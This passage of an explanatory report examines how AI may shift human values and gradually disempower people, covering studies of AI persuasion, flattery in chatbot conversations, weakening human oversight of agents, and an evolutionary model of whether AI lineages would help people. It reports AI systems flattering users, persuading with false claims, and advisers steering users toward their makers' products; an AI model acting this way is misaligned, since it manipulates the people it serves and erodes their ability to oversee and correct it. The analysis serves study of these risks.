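The researchers looked for a trend in 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with a moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. People were discussing more personal subjects, but the share also rose within those subjects. New Claude models came out in May, but the rise was too gradual for their release to explain all of it. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or Claude may have made fewer basic mistakes, so people had less reason to rate ordinary conversations and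 personal ones made up more of the sample. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right.

The study covers one company's product, and it treats each conversation separately, whereas values usually drift over months or years. It is good evidence that a small share of people let AI make moral judgements for them and enjoy doing so, but we don't yet know whether they end up with different values.

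### AI's words and AI's opinions

AI also influences people who never asked it for advice. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024, later expanded), Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed transcripts of about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. After ChatGPT came out, speakers used words it favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", much more often. Some may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT helped write, so Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) looked at 22.1 million words from unscripted podcasts about science and technology. They found a moderate rise in AI-favoured words and no consistent change in their synonyms.

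AI can evidently spread a habit through a population without people choosing it, since hardly any of those who picked up "delve" can have decided to talk more like ChatGPT. But people can say "delve" without changing their opinions.

Experiments show that AI can change opinions as well. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant set to favour one side. Both their writing and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side. Since the researchers had picked the side at random, good reasons can't explain why some people moved one way and some the other.

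AI can also change minds in a way that is easier to defend. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had 2,190 people talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model responded to the specific evidence they gave for it. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many of them would presumably be glad, on reflection, to have heard the counter-evidence.

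In practice, the two kinds of influence are hard to tell apart. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people and found that models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Someone can therefore believe that facts changed her mind when some of the claims were false.

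These experiments measured opinions about specific questions, often within minutes. A person's loyalty or wish for independence probably changes much more slowly, and nobody has followed AI users long enough to find out.

People may be able to learn some resistance. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes that teachers let students experience AI's failures in small doses, for example by having a chatbot flatter them and then showing them what it did. The idea comes from research on misinformation. In one field experiment, researchers showed about 5.4 million people short videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube ads, and viewers became better at recognising the techniques. Komissarov's evidence for AI is limited to informal observations from his own courses.

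### When people and AI train each other

The effect of a single AI suggestion may fade, but it can grow if the suggestion also changes the AI. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which people's choices produce data, companies train AI on the data, and the AI's suggestions affect what people choose next. It focuses on recommenders, the programs that pick what people see on social media, shopping sites and maps. Librarians and advertisers have always influenced people's choices, but recommenders do so in more places, faster and more persuasively. They also record each suggestion and response, and connect far more people and products.

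Suppose someone likes calm and quarrelsome videos equally, and a recommender shows her 10% more quarrelsome ones than calm ones because they get slightly more clicks. If her taste never changes, the imbalance stays at 10%. But if her taste catches up with what she sees, and the recommender then adds another 10% to the ratio each time, the ratio after eight rounds is 1.1⁸, or about 2.1. She is then watching more than twice as many quarrelsome videos as calm ones, and she might truthfully say that she gets what she likes.

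Pedreschi and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which users' interests narrowed quickly when a recommender predicted their behavior perfectly. Some randomness in users' choices and a larger supply of new items slowed this narrowing. They also describe a simulation of police software that sends officers wherever it predicts the most crime. Officers find more crime in those districts because they are there to see it, and their reports lead the software to send them back. Eventually the simulated pattern of crime looked nothing like the historical records.

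Evidence from real users is thinner. One study of YouTube found that the recommender could contribute to political polarisation, but mainly by following users' existing preferences. Pedreschi and colleagues say that hardly any research follows the feedback loop between users and recommender for more than one cycle. To do that, researchers would need to know what a platform recommended, how people reacted and when the company retrained its program, and companies rarely publish this.

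Chatbots also have feedback loops, because users' ratings and anything people publish about an AI system's answers can influence training. Jan Kulveit's *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* gives a harmless example. In May 2024, Google's AI suggested putting glue in pizza sauce, based on an old Reddit joke. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue.

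### A contented population

People on a hypothetical island make 90% of the important decisions in their lives and leave the other 10% to AI. They run their own council and schools, and argue a lot. Their children let AI write the laws and lessons but still vote on both, and their own share of the decisions falls to 70%. The next generation stops voting because the AI's proposals have always worked well, and the share falls to 50%. The generation after that lets AI settle disputes, suggest whom to marry and do most of the child-rearing, and the share falls to 30%.

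These last islanders live to 100 in good health. They spend their days on music, sport and friends, and nearly all of them say they are happy. Nobody has threatened them or lied to them. But their great-grandparents would be horrified to see them.

Suppose each generation will accept a fall of up to 25 percentage points in the share of decisions people make for themselves. If the share falls by 20 points per generation, each generation will accept the latest change. After three generations the total fall is 60 points, which the great-grandparents would reject. People can therefore agree to each step without anyone agreeing to the total change.

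The first generation's horror doesn't show that the changes were bad. Similar small steps could lead from a village where fathers chose their daughters' husbands to one where women choose for themselves, and the first generation there might have been just as horrified.

There is a good case for calling the island a catastrophe, because people can permanently lose the ability to shape their future and still be cheerful about it. The islanders' contentment is weak evidence that all is well, for the same reason that the Calcutta widows' answers were weak evidence about their health. If the AI's idea of a good life is slightly wrong, the islanders may be unable to tell. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, considers cultural change more insidious than a loss of economic or political power, because it undermines the values people would use to notice and resist the loss. Kulveit expects that the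 process "will probably feel fine", since people will develop a culture that justifies giving the future to AI.

The case against starts with the islanders being healthy, free from violence and satisfied, which few people in history have been. It is hard to name a victim, since the great-grandparents are dead and nobody alive has a complaint. Some people who work on AI would count the island as a success. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a big AI company who thinks permanent rule by a benevolent AI would be much better than everyone dying, though not the outcome they prefer. Teslo also discusses the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. She asks how anyone could establish that, and when most of humanity would have agreed to let the AI choose.

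Neither generation is an impartial judge, because people seem to favour the life they already have. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that most people would refuse to plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they liked. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard told people that they had always lived in such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. Nearly half chose to stay. The same preference could explain both the islanders' contentment and their great-grandparents' horror.

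The answer probably depends on details that the story leaves out. If the islanders learn about other ways of living and could take back all the decisions within a year by majority vote, they have chosen a quiet life that their ancestors would have disliked, and it is hard to call that a catastrophe. If the AI would ignore the vote, they have permanently lost control of their future, however much they enjoy their lives.

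The hardest case is an island where people could take decisions back from the AI but never want to, because AI brought them up. One test would be to let some of them run a village themselves for five years, with enough help to learn how, and then choose between the village and their old life. If they still preferred the AI's care, it would be hard to argue that the preference wasn't their own. If most of them wanted to stay in the village, the islanders' contentment had depended on not knowing the alternative.

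### What earlier generations can ask for

Some people will object that values have always changed, and that the dead have no right to decide what the living care about. Thomas Jefferson held a version of this view. In 1789 he wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs "to the living", and calculated that laws should expire after 19 years so that no generation could bind the next.

The objection is right that the great-grandparents' disapproval can't settle the matter. If people in 1800 had made their values permanent, there might still be slavery and almost nobody would have the vote. Building today's values permanently into a powerful AI would repeat the mistake, since people today are presumably wrong about some things too.

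But Jefferson's principle also counts against giving AI powers that nobody can take back, because the generation that did so would bind every later one far more tightly than any law could. The islanders' great-grandparents can reasonably ask their descendants to leave later people able to change course, though not to share their tastes, and their descendants can ask the same of them.

### Speed, uniformity and who steers

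AI might change values faster than earlier technologies did. Societies that farmed with ploughs had many generations to develop their beliefs about women, whereas a company can retrain a recommender within days. But a rapid change in values is not necessarily a bad one. In Gallup's polls, American approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021, and most people would call that progress. Speed matters mainly because it gives people less time to notice a bad change before it becomes normal.

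Uniformity is a more serious concern. Alesina and colleagues could detect the plough's effect only because most of the groups in their database had never used one. If every society had ploughed, people might still think that women's place in the home was a fact of nature. Most people who use AI rely on models from a few companies. Sharma and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which people who used AI produced more similar writing and ideas. But AI can also adapt to each user, and a world with thousands of very different AI companions might be more divided than today's. Even so, if nearly everyone used AI from early childhood, researchers would struggle to find anyone to compare them with.

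The third difference is in what steers the change. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*, a conference version of their paper on gradual disempowerment, that culture has stayed roughly in line with human preferences because it needed human participation. In his essay on the Xhosa, Kulveit describes an extreme example of an idea that harmed its believers. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Hardly anyone believes the prophecy now, partly because it ruined the community that believed it. Kulveit argues that ideas have always faced this limit, because they needed living people to spread them. If AI systems pass ideas mainly to one another, an idea could spread however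 much it harmed people.

Readers of the essay reasonably objected that the Xhosa survived and now number more than nine million, and that there is no particular reason to expect an idea that doesn't need people to harm them. One reader added that people already use their money and power badly by their own standards, so AI-made culture might differ only in degree. For now, most ideas that AI systems produce have to appeal to a person, who can ignore them or use another product.

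At present, companies do much of the steering through how they train their models. This is worrying if a company or government wants to push people's opinions in one direction, since it could do so in millions of private conversations at once. Company control also makes mistakes easier to correct than they were with the plough, which nobody could recall or redesign worldwide. Anthropic reports that flattery and excessive agreement have declined from one generation of its models to the next. But a company may miss such problems if it relies on customer satisfaction, because Claude's users gave higher ratings to the conversations most likely to distort their judgement.

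## The argument for gradual disempowerment

AI companies correct flaws in their models partly because they need to keep their customers. Kulveit and colleagues think much of what institutions do for people depends on similar needs. Employers pay wages because they need workers, and governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes and cooperation. If AI removed these needs, people would lose the influence they get from being needed.

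The paper describes a possible future and gives no probability or date for it, as EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out. But David Duvenaud, one of its six authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that he saw a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values.

### Six steps

The argument from harmful adaptation borrowed its main premises from this paper. In more detail, they are:

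1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI can increasingly do what institutions need people for.
3. Firms and governments that keep people in those roles lose ground to those that don't.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, in culture and in the state make one another worse.
5. People fail to act together in time to stop this.
6. Past some point, they can't get their influence back.

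Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions in line. One is deliberate, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other comes from institutions needing people to run them, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. A government that wants to lock up its opponents needs police officers, clerks and prison guards who are willing to help. In August 1991, a coup by hard-line Soviet leaders in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. With machines that followed orders, the plotters would not have needed that unit's cooperation.

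Adaptation enters the argument at the second and third steps, where each replacement is a sensible response to local conditions. Suppose claimants at a county benefits office wait six months for a decision. An AI system clears the backlog in a week and makes fewer mistakes than the clerks did. Making people wait would be hard to defend, so the office adopts the system and doesn't replace clerks who retire. Fifteen years later, nobody there can decide a claim without it, and if the county orders the office to unfairly cut off a group's benefits, there is no clerk to refuse or to call a newspaper.

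### Two firms

Competition can produce the same result even if some managers would rather keep their staff. Two firms start with equal shares of a market. One keeps people in every decision and grows 3% a year, while the other leaves most decisions to AI and grows 5%. After 50 years:

first firm's share = 1.03⁵⁰ / (1.03⁵⁰ + 1.05⁵⁰) = 4.38 / (4.38 + 11.47) ≈ 28%

The first firm is more than four times its original size, so its accounts would show half a century of steady growth. Its market share would fall much sooner if the gap in growth rates were larger. If the second firm grew 15% a year, the first would have about 10% of the market after 20 years.

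The first firm's managers probably wouldn't wait that long. After ten years at the original rates, the firm would hold about 45% of the market. If it then adopted its rival's methods and matched its growth, it would keep that share. The firm would have adapted successfully, but no firm in the market would still involve people in every decision.

The example assumes that AI gives a firm a lasting advantage, but it may not. Some customers will pay more to deal with a person, and a firm that lets AI decide everything may make an expensive mistake. People also still own both firms. The pressure disappears if a rule binds everyone. Regulators require at least two pilots on large passenger jets, so no airline loses business to a rival that flies without pilots. A similar rule would hold both firms at 50%, though each would be only 4.4 times its original size after 50 years instead of 11.5 times.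 Countries are harder to bind than firms because no regulator has authority over them.

### Why no AI has to seek power

In both the benefits office and the second firm, AI systems did what managers asked of them. None of them lied, hoarded resources or resisted being switched off. Carlsmith's argument fails if developers learn to build AI systems that never seek power, but the argument for gradual disempowerment could still hold. Selection among AI systems might also favour power-seeking ones, which would make matters worse, but the six steps don't rely on it.

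That is why Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. A perfectly obedient system passes on whatever pressures its owner is under. An earlier version of the idea appears in Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), though his version involves misaligned AI. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* credits Christiano with describing how humanity could go "out with a whimper".

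*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes another route to disempowerment. It argues that a single AI system with the correctly specified goal of improving human welfare would have little reason to preserve people's power to overrule it. Competition between firms and the reasoning of such a system could therefore each leave people formally in charge but unable to put their decisions into effect. A defence against only one of these would not prevent the other.

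### Oil money and the need for taxpayers

Some governments already need their people less than others do. A small workforce can pump a great deal of oil, and a government that sells it can leave most of its citizens untaxed. The economist Hossein Mahdavy called such countries rentier states in 1970. Moore argues in *Revenue, State Formation and Quality of Governance* that where rulers depended on taxes, representative government and military strength tended to reinforce each other, since a king who needed money for a war had to bargain with the people who had it. Researchers have traced many failings of poorer states to relying on oil, minerals or foreign aid rather than taxes.

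Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that oil exporters were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that they did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of profits that foreign companies used to keep. If they are right, oil threatens democracy when the money goes straight to the state. Taxes on AI profits could have much the same effect, because a government could collect them from a handful of companies.

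The Moscow Times' *How Taxes Help Build a Democracy* (2011) names two well-known exceptions, Norway and Britain, which had other industries and citizens who paid taxes. Both were democracies long before they found oil in the North Sea. Kuwait looked like another exception when the Carnegie Endowment (2008) pointed out that its politics were lively despite the state's growing dependence on oil. But in May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

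All of these countries still need workers. Norway taxes its workers heavily, and Kuwait relies on foreign workers, who make up most of its population and can't vote. Gulf citizens are perhaps the closest to being people whose work the state can do without. They get free healthcare and often a government job, but have little say in who governs. This resembles the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people live comfortably without influence. It is also some evidence against the harsher one, because rulers who could manage without their citizens' work have kept them comfortable anyway. But those rulers still have to worry about revolt, and about whether their soldiers would put one down.

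### Soldiers, workers and the vote

Governments that needed soldiers often gave them a vote. In Sweden, which introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle", and nearly all men could vote by 1911. In 1918, after millions of men had served in the army during the First World War, Britain extended the vote to almost all men and to most women over 30. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 19-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

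But Russia made nearly all men liable for military service in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906, while New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without asking them to fight. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites extended the vote mostly because they feared revolution. On that account, people won the vote because they could threaten revolt, whether or not the state needed them as soldiers.

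Being needed gives people influence only if they can also refuse to work. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on the people they enslaved, and used violence to stop them from withholding their work. The Soviet state also needed its workers but gave them few rights.

The need for conscripts was one of the reasons people got the vote, but neither Britain nor the United States took anyone's vote away because conscription ended. Britain's last conscripts left the army in 1963, and the United States ended its draft in 1973. This is good evidence against a simple version of the first step, since a right can survive as law and custom after the original reason for it has gone. It isn't conclusive, because both governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers.

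### From doing the work to checking it

So far, AI has mostly changed what people do at work without removing them from it. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), which draws on a study of more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing, found that workers increasingly supervise AI as it carries out processes they used to carry out themselves. MIT's summary compares this with the work of airline pilots and power plant operators, which can be interesting and well paid, but warns that some of the new jobs consist of tedious checking. The report found no consistent change in the skills workers needed. According to MIT Sloan, its interviews took place between 2023 and 2025, so they mostly concern much weaker models than today's.

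Companies that build AI have gone further. OpenAI's staff use its agent Codex for recruiting, sales and research as well as programming. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that they delegate whole tasks, run several at once and spend more of their time on review, but cautions that OpenAI is not a typical employer. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that AI agents at Anthropic put in six times as many working hours as the employees, and that hiring for entry-level technical jobs there has fallen sharply.

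Other research describes milder effects on employment. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, in which researchers heard about few layoffs but reduced hiring. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves, which would slow the second step considerably. Reduced hiring is easy to underrate, though, because people a company never hired can't go on strike and have no colleagues there to notice their absence.

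A supervisor keeps real influence only if she would notice a bad decision and could stop it. A loan officer who decides 20 applications in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each. If she instead approves 400 that an AI system has prepared, she has 72 seconds for each, and the system makes most of the decisions even though she still signs every loan.

Interviews with people who use AI agents suggest that this already happens in small ways. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), one person said they examined the agent's work at first but became "mindless" once it was clearly doing a good job. Others left only the work they considered unimportant unchecked, which is a reasonable use of their time. The researchers found no single behaviour that reliably showed whether someone was overseeing an agent properly, so an employer would learn very little from counting approvals. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh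 and Samir Passi argued in August 2026 that having to keep giving permission can itself make people pay less attention.

Armstrong and Shah suggest that employers can address this by planting deliberate errors and rewarding workers who catch them. They also found that companies used AI in very different ways and that workers had considerable freedom in how they used it, so competition has evidently not yet forced everyone to use it the same way.

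### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence in several parts of society at once. Workers who lost influence in the economy could normally ask the state to protect them, but companies that profit from replacing workers would have more money to spend on lobbying and shaping public opinion. They compare this with the tobacco industry, which used its wealth to influence politics and culture.

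Suppose a proposed law would require a person to review every refused mortgage. The banks that have already replaced their reviewers would save the most by defeating it, and those savings could pay for the campaign against it. The reviewers' union might once have testified against the banks, but it shrank when the reviewers lost their jobs. If the law failed, the other banks would let their reviewers go too, and next year's campaign for a similar law would be weaker. Changes in people's values could also make voters care less about the outcome.

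The same links can also work in the other direction. A strong union can win a law that helps keep it strong. The fourth step therefore depends on which side gains an advantage first. The paper gives better reasons to think that losses could spread than to think that they would spread too fast for any attempt to stop them.

### Whether people will push back

Polls consistently show that more Americans are concerned than excited about AI. In November 2026, voters also opposed the industry in most local ballots on data centres.

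These votes count against the fifth step, because residents of small towns defeated some of the richest companies in the world just by voting. But the opponents mainly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which neighbours can see or measure. When an office lets AI make its decisions, the neighbours have no such harm to complain about. A vote on a data centre also doesn't limit what AI may decide, and a company that one town turns away can build in another. Edelman found that near-daily use of AI was growing fast, so concern about AI may not stop people from relying on it.

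Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out organised resistance. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He thinks today's displaced workers may be better at organising than the Luddites were, because many are highly skilled professionals. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths, which would make a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely.

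People can resist a technology and still fail to stop it. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the looms stayed in use. Hollywood writers did much better, winning limits on how studios could use AI after a 148-day strike, largely because the studios couldn't make their shows without scripts. A studio whose AI wrote scripts that audiences liked could wait for the strikers to run out of money. Strikes today show what people can do while employers still need them, but the argument for gradual disempowerment is about what happens afterwards.

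Jedlička expects that a bloc of "AI-loyalists," whose jobs and investments depend on the technology, would defend it against a revolt. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a government might strengthen the existing order for decades by suppressing the unrest. His critique is a good reason not to take the fifth step for granted, but it doesn't show that a revolt would come early enough. Different national paths would help only if the slower countries could stay independent of the faster ones.

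### When a loss becomes permanent

People have lost political influence before and recovered it. In Louisiana, the number of Black registered voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, after the state introduced literacy and property tests. Most Black citizens could not vote again until after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Landowners needed Black workers throughout this period, which is another sign that being needed for work offers limited political protection.

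Black Southerners recovered the vote partly because some institutions still responded to them. Federal courts struck down discriminatory rules, and members of Congress from other states passed the Voting Rights Act. Economic pressure also helped. When Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, boycotted the buses in 1955, the bus company lost most of its passengers. People who had lost their place in the economy, the courts and the legislature together would have had a much harder time recovering the vote.

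*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how governments might reach that point. Officials keep moving staff and money from long-term planning to the most visible crisis, and rely on AI to fill the gaps. Eventually too few people understand the system well enough to challenge it, and training more would take money from the response to the next crisis. In Sahoo's simulation, this loss of expertise becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. Some common safeguards, such as a formal right to contest AI decisions, extend that to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent the loss.

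Those figures follow from the equations that Sahoo chose, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. The simulation still raises a problem with safeguards, because a right to challenge a decision does little good unless someone can work out what is wrong with it. Sahoo proposes using constitutions to protect the budgets of long-term institutions and requiring people to debate certain decisions themselves, even if that is slower. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise point out that people could keep their formal authority after losing their real influence. Elections would continue, and the loss would not be visible from the laws alone.

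### Whether owning capital would protect people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, objects that people can lose their wages without losing their wealth. If AI did all the work, the income would go to the machines' owners, who would still be people. It adds that AI systems might not get rich even if they earned wages. Companies could keep making more of them until their pay barely covered the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

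This is a strong reply to the idea that humanity as a whole would soon be poor. Suppose an AI-run fund with no human owner acquired 1% of the world's capital. If it reinvested all its returns and grew 10% a year, while people spent half of their returns and their capital grew 5%, the fund would need about 99 years to own half of the world's capital. A 50% tax on its returns would cut its growth to 5% and keep its share at 1%. People would have a long time to notice the fund, and they could contain it with a familiar tool if a government were still willing to collect the tax.

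The objection is much less reassuring for most individuals. The richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of household-owned shares, and someone who lives on wages would have little left if wages disappeared. The notes acknowledge this and predict that economic power will become very concentrated. It is debatable whether permanent rule by a few thousand owners would be an existential catastrophe, since some people would still be shaping the future, but nearly everyone else would have lost their say in it.

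Ownership also depends on enforcement. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have seized property and revoked rights before. A pensioner with £100,000 in shares can go to court if a company cheats her, and the ruling counts because the state enforces it. If the state no longer needed her taxes or cooperation, she would be relying on its habits and goodwill. Those may last a long time, as the right to vote did after conscription ended.

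### Whether AI advisers would warn people

The notes make another objection, which is harder to answer. If people learned to build honest and highly capable AI systems, leaders could ask those systems whether their current course would end with them losing control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps a few dozen people would need to cooperate. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which gives each of them a reason to keep promises, and AI could help them negotiate. The notes doubt that such people would compete until they had lost their own power, and guess that universal disempowerment with alignment solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

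They also doubt that handing decisions to AI would be bad in itself. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might get them more of what they want. A slow process would leave time to study the problem and respond to it.

But people can receive an accurate warning and still be unable to act on it alone. If the manager of the first firm asked whether to keep people in every decision, an honest adviser would tell her that switching raises her firm's growth from 3% to 5% whatever her rival does. The adviser might add that both firms' staff would keep more influence if neither firm switched, but to act on that she would need an agreement her rival couldn't secretly break. The disagreement is therefore about how fierce the competition is and how well AI can help people make and enforce such agreements. The two-pilot rule suggests that such agreements are feasible within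 an industry, though the history of arms races is less encouraging.

People might also avoid honest advisers. After making these objections, the notes' author tries to construct the best case for the other side and finds it more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 companies build leading models and hundreds more adapt them for sale. Customers increasingly choose AI that plays down the long-term risks, and adopt beliefs that justify their choice. Some still want the truth and warn the others, who take the warnings as attacks on their status. Those who want the truth also use less AI and start fewer companies, so they gradually lose influence.

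Even good advice can leave someone with less control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who relies on an AI adviser, and measures what she has lost by her original goals:

disempowerment = what she could have achieved with no adviser − what she can now expect to achieve

Suppose a shop owner could have scored 70 out of 100 by herself but scores 90 with a helpful adviser. The measure is then −20, which means she has gained. After ten years of following the adviser's advice, she would score only 40 without it, because she has lost touch with her suppliers and no longer understands her accounts. If the adviser's maker then starts steering her towards its own products and her score falls to 50, the measure rises to 20. She is now worse off than if she had never had an adviser, but her score would drop to 40 if she stopped using it.

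In the model, under certain assumptions, a person can secure less without the adviser as its influence over her grows, even if her goals never change. A benevolent adviser can make up for this loss, but she is protected only as long as it stays benevolent or she keeps enough independence to leave.

Another doubt in the notes is whether AI could stay only slightly misaligned for long. Millions of fairly trustworthy systems could work on fixing the remaining flaws, and each improvement would help with the next. Systems untrustworthy enough to sabotage that work would instead pose the danger of a takeover by power-seeking AI. The author still thinks there could be a case in between, in which people know how to make AI truthful but decide not to. Better alignment research would do little about that, because companies would be selling the flattering advisers on purpose.

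## Whether mutual dependence would protect people

Even if institutions stopped needing people, AI systems would still need them for chips, electricity and repairs. Samuel Butler, later a novelist, made a similar argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press. He predicted that machines would one day rule the world and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us. But he thought the machines would probably treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones.

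Butler's comparison with farm animals is less comforting than he made it sound. People depend on chickens for food, yet most of the chickens they eat spend short lives in crowded sheds. Dependence gives one side a reason to keep the other alive and useful, but not necessarily to treat it well. Butler also saw that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without people, and he ended his letter by calling for the destruction of every machine.

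### When helping people pays

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the MIT economist Andrew Lo and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao turned Butler's suggestion into a mathematical model. Like Hendrycks, they assume that natural selection acts on AI systems, but they ask when it would favour systems that help people.

In the model, AI systems belong to competing lineages, such as the model families of different companies, and each lineage consists of many copies. A copy can use some of its resources for a service to people, such as public health work, or use them all to make more copies. Healthier people can support more AI, but that benefits every lineage, including those that didn't help. If a lineage helps people, its rivals will therefore outgrow it unless it gains some advantage they don't share.

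Shared failures can make helping people advantageous for a lineage of AI systems. In September 2026, OpenAI reported running about 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematics problem, and a fault in the model or computers they shared could have stopped them all. If people repair the systems that have helped them and neglect the rest, a lineage that helps people gives up a little in every ordinary period but recovers faster after a disaster.

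| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f | Share of a lineage's copies that help people |
| p | Chance of a shared failure in one cycle of training and release, which lasts three months to a year |
| c | Share of its resources that a copy gives up by helping |
| s | Chance that people restore a copy that helped; for a copy that didn't help, the chance is 1 − s |
| r | 2s − 1, the difference between those two chances |
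| hH | New copies that people's repairs add for each copy they restore after a failure |
| hA | Copies that the lineage can restore for each existing copy without people |
| m | New copies that a copy produces in a normal cycle if it doesn't help |

A lineage grows by multiplication, so a single cycle in which it shrinks to nothing cancels all its earlier growth. Lo and Zhao therefore look for the f with the highest average logarithm of growth. If people offer only restoration, this average is:

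p·ln[(1 − s)hH + hA + f·r·hH] + (1 − p)·ln[m(1 − f·c)]

The part multiplied by p covers cycles with a failure, when helping speeds up recovery. The rest covers normal cycles, when helping costs resources. The average is highest at:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The formula applies only when s is above ½, because if people restore copies at random, helping brings no advantage and selection does not favour it.

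If people never make mistakes and AI can't repair itself, the insurance is worth p/c, because the derivative of the average is zero when p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − fc), which simplifies to f = p/c. The term with 1 − s reduces this value to account for repairs that people waste on copies that didn't help, and the term with hA/hH does the same for AI's ability to repair itself.

Suppose a shared failure strikes in 2% of cycles (p = 0.02) and helping costs a tenth of a copy's resources (c = 0.1):

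| Targeting (s) | Self-repair (hA/hH) | Calculation | Share that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 − 0.98 × 0.1/0.8 | about 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 − 0.98 × 0.1 | about 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 − 0.1225 − 0.1225 | 0 |

Even in the best of these cases, selection favours helping people only a fifth of the time. If people's targeting is less than about 86% accurate, selection favours no help at all, however much AI depends on them. Perfect targeting also stops working once AI's capacity to repair itself reaches about 20% of people's capacity to repair it.

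People can do much better if they also reward helpful systems in normal times. When targeting is 90% accurate and helping uses a tenth of a copy's resources, a reward worth 12.5% of a copy's normal output fully offsets that loss. Selection then favours helping all the time, even if failures are rare. Customers already give such rewards by paying for AI they like, and most of the paper's more pessimistic results don't include these rewards. But customers may pay for what pleases them rather than what helps them, as the high ratings for Claude's riskier conversations suggest.

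The calculation also assumes that copies of the same system act independently, so a fifth of them can help while the others don't. Lo and Zhao show that if all copies act alike, selection favours either always helping or never helping. With 90% accurate targeting and no self-repair, the favoured share in the example would then fall from 0.08 to 0. With perfect targeting, it would rise from 0.20 to 1, because a lineage that didn't help would disappear at the first failure. Copies of one AI model share the same internal settings, so they may well behave alike.

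### How much help people would need

Selection could favour some help but too little to keep people from dying out. Lo and Zhao describe the growth of the human population over one human generation as:

growth = γ + Λ[f·β₊ − (1 − f)·β₋]

Here γ is the growth rate without AI, β₊ is the benefit from AI that helps, and β₋ is the harm from AI that serves only its own growth. Λ measures how strongly AI affects people and rises towards a limit as AI becomes more abundant relative to them.

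People avoid decline if growth is at least zero when Λ is at its limit. Collecting the terms with f gives γ + Λ·f(β₊ + β₋) − Λ·β₋ ≥ 0, which means:

f ≥ (β₋ − γ/Λ) / (β₊ + β₋)

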